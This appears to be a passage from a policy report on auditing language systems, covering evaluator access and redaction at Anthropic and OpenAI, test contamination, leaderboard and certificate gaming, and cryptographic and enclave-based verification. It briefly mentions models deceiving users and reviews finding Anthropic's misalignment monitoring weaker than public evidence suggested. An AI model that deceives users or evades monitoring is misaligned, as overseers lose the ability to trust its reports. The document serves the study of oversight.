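A language model's decision is harder to explain than a conventional credit score, which may depend on only a few factors. To help explain a rejection, a vendor could resubmit the CV with one employment gap removed and report whether the applicant now passes. The vendor can do this without disclosing the model's weights, but it must have kept the version of the model that made the decision, and it should run each CV several times if the output varies.

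US courts have reached different results in cases about other kinds of software:

- In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, although the defendant could not see how the software calculated it. The court required written warnings about the score's limitations.
- In 2017, a federal judge in Houston let teachers pursue a due process claim because they could not check the secret calculations behind scores that could cost them their jobs.
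- In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave a defendant's experts access to the source code of DNA analysis software under a protective order, which limited what they could do with it.

The Houston judge's reasoning is the most useful for public bodies that buy language systems. If a fair process is impossible without disclosing the company's secret, the remedy is to stop using the scores for such decisions, and the company can keep its secret. The affected person should not suffer because the agency chose a product that nobody could check.

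### Contracts that restrict testing and publication

A contract can keep information private even if that information is not a trade secret. Some software licences forbid customers to run tests comparing a product with others, or to publish the results without the vendor's consent. In 2003, a New York court barred Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, from using such wording because the court found it deceptive. The decision did not outlaw these bans in general. A 2016 US law voids many standard terms that stop individuals from publishing honest reviews, but it does not apply to a contract that a hospital negotiated.

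A vendor can also prevent a test by refusing access, as Thomson Reuters did at first with its main legal research tool. A non-disclosure agreement can keep a problem secret after someone has found it. A hospital bound by a broad agreement might be unable to warn another hospital that the AI scribe they both use confuses two drugs. Hospitals have the most bargaining power before they sign, so they should insist then on the right to test the product, publish its error rate and report faults to regulators and other users.

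A company with the right to approve an audit report can block an unfavourable one, which goes well beyond the usual check for factual mistakes. Redacting particular passages can be reasonable if readers can see where something is missing and the auditor can explain how much it matters. Delay can make a finding useless, since a finding about an AI scribe published a year late may describe a version no clinic still uses.

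Brundage and colleagues write that AI developers usually grant access through individual contracts and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Readers seldom see the terms of these contracts. The recent agreements between AI companies and their evaluators are useful because the evaluators have published several of the conditions.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms for evaluators

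In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". According to Reuters, both companies nevertheless sought significant control over publication when negotiating with evaluators. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that they were still seeking strict control on 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

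On 15 October, Anthropic announced an arrangement that gives staff of the nonprofit METR employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explains that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

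A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. Transluce detailed its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo detailed some of its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for a team of six | Selected models, records and staff, within an agreed scope |
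| Control over the report | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce has editorial control but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information; Apollo's terms exclude requests made simply because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work, but concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's commitment.

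The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. Transluce's staff will examine at least one such model during their six weeks at OpenAI. If they find that it deceives its users, they can tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive their complete findings, but they can't tell the public. The ban may protect an unreleased product, but it also keeps the public from learning about a fault that could affect OpenAI's own work.

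Apollo's terms contain an unusual rule about interviews. In an explanation quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo says it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule guards against reporting one person's mistake as fact. But if an engineer says a monitoring system was switched off for a week, and Apollo finds no record of it, OpenAI can keep the claim out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

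That right to explain the limits is the best feature of these agreements. Transluce may likewise state publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report which requests for more access OpenAI approved or refused. A hospital or an auditor of medical software could ask for the same terms. They are a small burden for an honest vendor, and they keep readers from mistaking a heavily edited report for a complete one.

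Anthropic does not offer every firm the terms it offers METR. According to Stan, it told Reuters that it keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while they learn how its models work. Readers therefore need to know the terms of each assessment, since the company's general promise of independence may not describe them.

### How withheld material changes a conclusion

Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks from its models shows how much redaction can mislead a careful reader. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers models acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

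Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version now know from the review to trust the monitoring less, but they can't judge how much less because the examples are still secret.

Anthropic could veto this review or redact any part of it, under terms agreed before the October announcement. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions while the company was checking the text. The published review is therefore good evidence of how Anthropic behaved on this occasion, but much weaker evidence about vetoes in general, because a review that a company had blocked would not be published.

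Wording can also hide an important difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's statement about how much AI was speeding up its research. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the overall speed-up had plausibly exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording would fit a speed-up of 1.3 as well as 1.97.

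METR wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) with access to the private version of the report and other confidential data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use in mid-July were low, and also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

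Access to underlying data also helps outsiders catch simple mistakes. In a review of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A vendor's summary of clinicians' opinions about a scribe could contain the same kind of error, which nobody could find without the individual answers.

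In December 2026, Anthropic and a parliamentary committee disagreed over who besides the evaluator may see redacted evidence. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report on AI research at the company. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter on 4 December because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

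The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to refuse to share it with a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's distinction is sound, although every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. The EU Court drew a similar distinction in the Dun & Bradstreet case, under which a public authority sees the disputed material before anyone decides what to release. That ruling gives no rights to a British parliamentary committee, but its procedure would suit disputes of this kind.

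### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers who test a product without permission may face claims for breach of contract, unauthorised computer access or misuse of trade secrets. Even a weak claim can be expensive to defend, so a university or charity may abandon a sound test after one letter from a vendor's lawyers.

Existing law partly protects people who disclose trade secrets. Under the EU Directive, courts must reject a trade secret claim against someone who exercised freedom of expression, or who revealed wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. In the United States, a person can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The US rule would cover a vendor's employee who reports illegal conduct to a regulator, but not one who posts the same documents online.

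Auditors also face less risk of prosecution under US computer crime law than they once did. In a 2020 case about researchers who wanted to use fake accounts to test job websites for discrimination, a federal court concluded that breaking the sites' terms of service would not by itself be a crime under the federal hacking law. Two years later, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue researchers for breach of contract or close their accounts.

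US copyright law is another possible obstacle because it restricts bypassing the technical locks on software. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress declined to create an exemption for research into bias and other faults in generative AI. The Copyright Office had advised that the difficulties researchers described came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from that law. Researchers therefore need protection against suspended accounts as well as lawsuits.

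Brundage and colleagues propose targeted safe harbours, rules that shield good-faith auditors and safety researchers from legal action if they follow established best practices. They want the protection to be narrow enough to avoid a liability gap, in which nobody is liable for real damage. For example, it should cover a researcher who tests a scribe with actors' voices, but not one who copies real patients' records from the vendor's server. Companies can promise similar protection without waiting for legislation, as the 2025 proposal for AI flaw reports also recommends.

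The conditions can reasonably require researchers to protect personal data and to report exploitable security faults privately before publishing them. Requiring the vendor's approval before testing, however, would bring back the veto and exclude the independent researchers who most need protection.

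## Can a result be checked while the model or test data stays secret?

Outsiders can confirm that a score is genuine while the model and the test data both stay secret, if they trust the organisation that holds the data, the maker of a computer chip or a mathematical proof. Confirming the score doesn't show whether the test was good, so someone independent still has to examine the test.

### Why auditors keep test data secret

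Auditors have two good reasons to withhold test data. A vendor may train its product on published test items, and recordings or case files may contain personal data. The first risk no longer matters once the auditor retires the test, but a recording of a patient describing her depression is just as private ten years later.

Suppose an AI scribe gets a drug wrong in 3% of consultations, but the vendor trained it on a third of the test recordings and it makes no mistakes on those. The measured error rate is then 2%, or in general e(1 − s), where e is the true error rate and s is the share of the test recordings the scribe has memorised. Outsiders seldom see the training data, so they rarely know s.

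Training on material that resembles the test can also raise a score a lot. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles Arena conversations, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Hiding the exact test items would not necessarily have prevented this. The gain is harmless if the test resembles real use, because a scribe trained on more consultations may well do the job better, but it is misleading if the model has mainly learned what Arena voters like.

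A vendor can also inflate its score on a secret test by taking it many times. Singh and colleagues found that Arena let a few companies test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If a vendor tested 27 versions of a scribe, each 90% accurate, on 500 consultations, the best would score about 92.7% by luck. The gain would be smaller if the versions tended to fail on the same consultations.

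The researchers recommend that Arena permanently publish every submitted result and limit private versions, for example to three at a time. Several of them have an interest in the outcome because they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. But the remedy is sound for any secret test, since a buyer who sees all 27 scores can't mistake the luckiest for a typical one.

### Ways to keep a test private

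| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral body holds the whole test | Totals only | Readers must trust the body's correct answers |
| A public sample with a hidden remainder | The correct answers in the sample | Vendors can train on the sample |
| Rotating sets | Old items, if the auditor releases them | A change in the score may come from the new items |
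| Release after retirement | Everything, but late | The product may have changed, and patients' recordings remain private |
| Controlled access for researchers | Items and correct answers, under supervision | Few people can look, and they may not be free to publish what they find |
| Marker strings in released files | Whether a model has probably trained on a file | The marker may not survive copying |

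Auditors can publish a sample of the test data, keep the rest hidden, and look for contamination by comparing a product's error rates on the two parts. This takes a fairly large test. If an AI scribe makes 10 errors on 500 public recordings and 20 on 500 hidden ones, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. With 20 and 40 errors on sets of 1,000, the figure falls to about 1%. The comparison works only if the auditor divided the recordings at random.

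An auditor can replace a quarter of the test items each year and compare products from different years on the items that remain. Replacing every item at once protects better against leaks, but then nobody can tell whether an error rate rose from 3% to 4% because the scribe got worse or because the new recordings were harder.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, plan to put a canary string, a random sequence of characters that nobody would write by chance, in every file of their engineering test when they release it. If a model can complete the string, it has almost certainly trained on a file that contains it. A model that fails to complete it may still have trained on the test, because the developer may have removed the string or used a copy without it. For a speech test, a string in the transcript wouldn't mark the audio.

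They are also keeping a private set of problems to detect contamination later. A program generates the problems, so they can easily produce new ones, but an auditor of speech recognisers would have to find and record new speakers.

### Hidden tests and hosted products

A test set stops being fully private once someone uses it on a product that runs on the vendor's computers, because the vendor receives every item. Some developers promise certain customers not to retain their data, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators may be unable to verify such a promise. For this reason, OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a puzzle test whose creators also keep a fully private set.

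Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, which they define with sets. Let P be the information that a party wants to keep private and R the information that it requires from the other. The problem exists when

P(vendor) ∩ R(auditor) ≠ ∅ and P(auditor) ∩ R(vendor) ≠ ∅

An auditor may want to inspect a scribe's weights, which the vendor wants to keep secret. The vendor wants to watch what the auditor does with them, but this could reveal the auditor's test recordings. A neutral intermediary could see both sides' material, but the vendor would have to give up some control. Bucknall and colleagues consider the objection that secrecy protects bad auditors from criticism. They suggest that an outside body could accredit auditors, or that auditors could disclose more when the test material is less sensitive.

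One way to keep test data secret is to have developers submit their models for testing. Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024) did this in *AI Evaluation Authorities*, presented at the AI conference AAAI. They audited named-entity recognition, the task of finding names, dates and similar items in text. In their system, a developer uploads a model, and the system runs it on data the developer cannot see and releases only totals. Their example compared how well three models recognise personal names that are common in different languages.

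A hospital might use a language model to remove patients' names before sharing notes. If the model missed many Somali names, it would expose Somali patients. Error totals for each language would reveal the pattern, but not which names the model missed or whether the auditor had labelled some wrongly. Chadda and colleagues want developers to fix the general fault instead of individual test items, so they accept that reporting only totals "may obscure specific failure modes". An auditor could reduce the loss of detail by giving the developer examples of the same fault from outside the live test.

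Reusing a test also saves a lot of work, as long as its data stays hidden. McGregor, Brennen and Hostetler report in *Is your AI a "Clever Hans"?* that an earlier audit of the language model RoBERTa, on which this one builds, took eight people several months. They argue that the extra cost of testing each further model can be close to zero.

### Can readers trust scores from M-GATE?

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) keep the test items secret in *M-GATE*, a benchmark that measures models' command of 30 languages with a translation task and a grammar task. They publish their methods, their results and some examples that are not in the live test. They conclude that "a reader can trust the reported scores without inspecting the items", because professional annotators have checked the automatic judges.

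That argument covers only part of the benchmark. In the translation task, a model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and three model judges compare the two English versions. Annotators checked the judges on 300 of these round trips. This is good evidence that the judges can compare English sentences, but weaker evidence about the translation into the other language, because a model could choose a wrong word in Kinyarwanda and still translate it back to the right English one.

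The grammar task asks whether a sentence contains an error and scores the reply against a linguist's label instead of using the judges, so a reader has to trust the labels. Burkert and colleagues accepted a sentence only if at least two of five models misjudged it, then selected the hardest. This also tends to select sentences with wrong labels, because a model that judges a mislabeled sentence correctly appears to fail.

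Suppose linguists write 1,000 sentences and label 10 of them wrongly. If the selection rule keeps nine of those 10 and one in ten of the other 990, it keeps 108 sentences, and the share with wrong labels rises from 1% to about 8%. Two other linguists reviewed each M-GATE candidate, and the team discarded about 17% of the candidates, which probably removed most mistakes, but outsiders can't tell how many remain. The published examples don't show this either, because they come from sentences the team left out of the live test, not a random sample of live items.

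The selection also affects what a score means. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance. The best model scored 0.36 on the live grammar items but 0.94 on ordinary ones. Burkert and colleagues disclose this difference. Without that disclosure, even a careful reader could wrongly conclude from the lower score that the model knows little grammar.

M-GATE's test items are also only partly secret. The team seeks terms that forbid model providers from training on the items or retaining them, but not every provider offers such terms. The team reuses the same items, so each test exposes them further. The tested models never receive the correct answers, which limits the damage, but a provider could pay linguists to work them out.

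Readers can therefore trust the translation scores more than the grammar scores, and comparisons between models more than the absolute figures. An independent linguist could make the scores more trustworthy by checking a random sample of live items in confidence. The team could also release each model's result on every numbered item without the text. But a developer with ten models on the leaderboard might work out many of the labels by matching the models' patterns of right and wrong answers to its own logs, so it would be safer to give these results only to approved researchers.

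### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets someone fix the contents of a file publicly without revealing them. It works like a sealed envelope:

1. The auditor adds a long random number to the test file and calculates a hash of the two together.
2. The auditor publishes the hash before scoring starts.
3. After retiring the test, the auditor releases the file and the random number.
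4. Anyone can recalculate the hash and see whether it matches.

The hash reveals nothing useful about the file, and nobody can feasibly find a different file that gives the same hash. The random number hashed with the file is needed when the content is easy to guess. Without it, somebody could hash the name of every licensed drug and find the one that matches a committed answer.

A vendor can commit to its model in the same way, so it can't replace the model after seeing the test. The hash is of little use unless someone eventually opens the file, but if the test contains patients' recordings, the auditor can show the file to a trusted inspector instead of the public.

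Hashing an ordinary file is quick, and a larger model only takes longer. A vendor can also commit to the intermediate values that a model computes while it answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that this took 5.8 milliseconds for the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B. The vendor then reveals the values along one path through the network for checking. Proving the whole computation with an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds. Checking one path is much faster, but it can miss a change elsewhere in the network.

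A cryptographic commitment proves only that a file hasn't changed. A vendor could commit to an accurate model, pass the audit with it, and then sell a scribe that runs a cheaper one.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used one in *Attestable Audits* to run a secret test on a secret model:

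1. The enclave starts from a published program and creates an encryption key.
2. The hardware signs a report that identifies the program and the key. Engineers call this an attestation, but it comes from the hardware and is not a mere promise by the vendor.
3. The vendor and the auditor check the report, then encrypt the model and the test so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
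5. The hardware signs a record linking that result to hashes of the model, the test data and the test code, and the record goes into a public log.

If the vendor also runs the live product in an enclave, customers can later use a similar check to confirm that the model answering them is the one that was tested, which a simple commitment does not let them do.

The prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on ordinary processors because the enclaves did not support graphics processors (GPUs).

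| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU, less compressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave costs 2.2 times as much as the same processor cores without one, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares ordinary processors with the GPU. In the enclave, generating 500 medical notes of 400 tokens (words or word fragments) each would take about 30 hours and cost about $12, which is affordable for an audit but far too slow for a busy clinic. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with GPUs that support enclaves.

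The lower accuracy matters more than the cost. The enclave can prove that a compressed model came from the full model, but the two may still make different mistakes, so a hospital that uses the full model needs a test of that model.

Everyone must also trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. Researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. Running the same audit on hardware from several makers would let readers choose which maker to trust but also increase the risk of a leak, because breaking any one enclave would expose the secrets.

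AI developers have their own reasons to improve enclave technology. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes similar tools for protecting model weights and users' data. An agency such as Germany's BAMF could use an enclave to let outside researchers test its dialect software on real asylum recordings without hearing them. Someone with permission to listen would first have to prepare the correct answers for scoring the software.

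### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a vendor show that a model produced a particular output without revealing the weights. The vendor commits to the weights, runs the model and produces a proof that anyone can check. This relies on the fact that checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it.

A simple example is multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, which is most of what a language model does. If the vendor says that the product is C, a checker can choose a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

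A(Br) = Cr

This check needs far fewer multiplications than calculating AB. When the calculation is done modulo a prime number p, each entry of r is chosen at random from the p possible values. If C is wrong, the two sides then agree with a probability of at most 1/p, so with a p of about two billion, a wrong answer would almost never pass. Modern proof systems use more elaborate random checks on numbers that the vendor has committed to but the checker never sees.

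In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues proved that committed weights came from training on committed data, and could then prove facts about the model or the data. Their method hid the weights and data but not the model's architecture, and they demonstrated it on image classifiers and simple recommender systems. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) aims to make such proofs of training efficient for large language models.

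In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved that an output came from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The proof for 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving 500 consultations of the same length would take about 13 hours and cost $32. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

The largest model in these papers is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes, can prove the model's output while hiding its weights. By default, each proof checks only one output token. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal server needs to read the same text.

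Sable and FlashProve both prove that an output came from a substitute model that calculates with whole numbers. Normal servers instead round decimals, and the rounding can change with the hardware or the number of requests. Sable's substitute for the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a sample of text. Many of the differences may be harmless, but one could change the name of a drug. The proof therefore applies to a hospital's AI scribe only if the scribe uses the whole-number version.

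Song tries to avoid this by proving random samples of the calculations that the real server performs, within a tolerance for rounding. If a share σ of the work is bad, k random samples catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^k

If half of the work is bad, checking ten random samples gives a 99.9% chance of finding at least one bad piece. Song uses 105 samples from each of three groups because a dishonest vendor could keep trying until a proof passed. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, a vendor whose work was half bad would have only about a one in two trillion chance of getting past 105 samples.

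By default, however, the system accepts a response even if just under half of its tokens break the committed rule for choosing words. It could detect a vendor secretly switching to a cheaper model, but not a vendor changing a single drug name. Its full proofs have also so far covered much smaller models than FlashProve's have.

### Which method suits which audit?

| Method | What it proves | Measured cost | Largest language model in these papers | What readers must still trust |
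|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A file has not changed since a certain date | 5.8 milliseconds for one run's intermediate values | 7 billion parameters, though a plain file hash has no practical limit | That the committed file is the one in use |
| Enclave | An agreed test gave this result on this model | 2.2 times the same processors without an enclave | 8 billion parameters, compressed | The hardware's maker |
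| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model produced this output | 71 to 93 times normal reading time for FlashProve | 400.7 billion parameters | The cryptography, the software and the match between the proved model and the product |

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where the parties won't trust any hardware and want evidence that others can recheck later. It recommends sampling for large volumes of requests, and enclaves where the parties trust the hardware's maker. An enclave or a neutral tester would be enough for most audits of AI scribes, since a hospital that already trusts a cloud company with patients' records takes on little extra risk by also trusting its chips.

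None of these papers proves the output of a complete scribe. If the speech recogniser had already turned "Celexa" into "Celebrex", a proof for the language model could still confirm that it processed the transcript correctly.

### A correct score on a bad test

All three methods can help show that a vendor didn't fake a score, but a genuine score can still be misleading. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a vendor who knows the audit data in advance can obtain a valid certificate of more than 99% accuracy for a model that is less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. The cryptography works as intended, because the model does achieve the certified score on the audit data. Six of the nine published certification schemes examined in the paper were at least partly vulnerable.

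The experiment shows what a dishonest vendor could do, but it isn't evidence of what vendors usually do. An honest vendor can have a milder version of the same problem if its training data happens to include the test data.

The vendor should commit to the model before the auditor tests it, and the test data should be independent of the model and its training. Luck and colleagues warn against using known public test sets, and against reusing a test once the vendor has learned much of it. A standing test like the one for named entities can therefore be reused for many audits if the auditor releases only totals, but not if developers can submit unlimited versions and learn a little from each score.

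Even new test recordings can leave out the kinds of patients a hospital treats, and cryptography can't detect this. An expert independent of both the vendor and the auditor should therefore examine the recordings in confidence and publish a description of who is in them.

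## Who appoints auditors, and what does the law require?

The company that sells a language system, or the organisation that uses it, usually chooses and pays the auditor. The law seldom changes this. The EU will let most providers of high-risk language systems assess themselves, and no general US federal law requires an outside audit. New York City requires one for some hiring tools, but researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 published audits.

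### Why it matters who pays

An auditor who hopes for another contract next year has a reason to be lenient. Error rates depend heavily on the marking standard, as the August 2026 test of AI scribes showed, so a vendor could get a much better result by hiring the most lenient auditor, even if nobody falsifies anything.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this matters. The state required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the arrangement for about half of 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and repeated some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid more for accurate reports.

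Under the old arrangement, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, although the true figures were often above it. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants later polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of a medical note.

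### Ways to make auditors more independent

| Remedy | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public auditor | The state | Taxpayers | Few staff, and often no power over private companies |
| Pooled funding | Whoever runs the pool | All vendors, through a levy | Vendors may gain control of the pool |
| Accreditation | The auditee, from an approved list | The auditee | Approved auditors still compete for clients |
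| An overseer of auditors | The auditee | The auditee | It finds lenient audits only afterwards |
| Assignment by a clearinghouse | A neutral body | The auditees, through fees | The assigned auditor may lack the right expertise |

Accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors, but a competent one may still want to please a client. Congress therefore created an overseer for US financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The board inspects audit firms' work and punishes bad audits, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. EU law takes a similar approach to the yearly audits of very large online platforms. An auditor may not take a fee that depends on the result, sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit, or audit it for more than ten years in a row.

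Pooled funding need not cost much. Canada's national programme for AI scribes covers about 14.4 million patient encounters a year. Suppose the market has 20 products, and a clinician at C$150 an hour takes 20 minutes to check one note against its recording, so each check costs C$50. A sample of 300 notes per product is usually enough to reveal an error that occurs in 1% of notes. Checking that many for all 20 products would cost C$300,000, or about two cents per encounter.

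The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of these remedies. The federal government would set up a clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the auditors. According to the proposal, private auditors should do the testing under government oversight because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

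But a federal clearinghouse might face some of the same political pressure. The opt-in is a bigger weakness, because a company that expects a bad result can stay out. Buyers could correct for this by refusing products from companies that don't take part. A similar proposal for credit rating agencies also failed. Issuers of securities usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them. In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a board assign the agencies, but the final law ordered a study instead, and no such board followed.

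### The Forum's five conditions

Some evaluators have tried to set the terms themselves. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September about evaluators who work inside frontier AI companies. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier companies must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.
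- Each company takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies may redact only to protect certain critical interests, such as privacy and security, and only within a time limit.
- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and the funding continues after a bad report.
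- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The letter's conditions would let OpenAI pay its own evaluators, provided that the amount did not depend on the findings and a critical report could not end the funding. OpenAI's first agreements, announced two months later, fall short of the conditions on publication and access. Several signatories run or work for organisations that would do the evaluations, so they have an interest in the terms, but that doesn't make the terms unreasonable.

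The conditions on payment and retaliation would suit a hospital's scribe audit just as well, though its auditor would rarely need the same access as a senior employee.

### Do companies act on the findings?

An independent audit does little good if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public evidence of how companies respond. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

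The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own safety frameworks. Among 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, they found no specific and proportionate response to 154 (86%). A response counted only if the company publicly documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and attributed it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

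The 86% figure would count a developer as not responding even if it quietly fixed the fault or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. The share of faults left unrepaired could therefore be much lower, though outsiders can't tell by how much. The study also covers only frontier models, so it gives no rate for vendors of medical or legal software.

A law could require a written public response to each audit finding within, say, 60 days. This could fix the lack of evidence more easily than the faults themselves. Public auditors already publish such responses. Ontario's Auditor General, for example, published Supply Ontario's answers, which show which recommendations about AI scribes the agency accepted and which it refused. The Belfer Center's study similarly recommends formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, modelled on those for food, drugs, energy, transport and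 finance.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, or if it is part of certain regulated products. Whether a language system is high-risk depends on what a customer uses it for.

| Language system | Status under the Act |
|---|---|
| A tool that ranks job applications | High-risk (employment) |
| Software that marks exam essays | High-risk (education) |
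| Software that classifies emergency calls | High-risk (essential services) |
| Dialect recognition used to assess an asylum claim | Very probably high-risk (migration) |
| A legal research tool | High-risk if a court uses it to research or apply the law, but not if a law firm does |
| Translation of documents for an asylum file | Possibly exempt as a preparatory task |
| An AI scribe | Not in Annex III, but possibly high-risk if it is a medical device |

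A provider can declare that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk because it only does preparatory work or a narrow procedural task. The Act's preamble gives speech processing and the translation of initial documents as examples. Yet an error as small as "we" for "I" can damage an asylum claim, and the official may never see the original. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so most tools that rank applicants should remain within the rules. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* (2026).

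Like the logging duties, most of the other rules for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Union cited delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessment as reasons for the postponement.

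#### Who assesses the system

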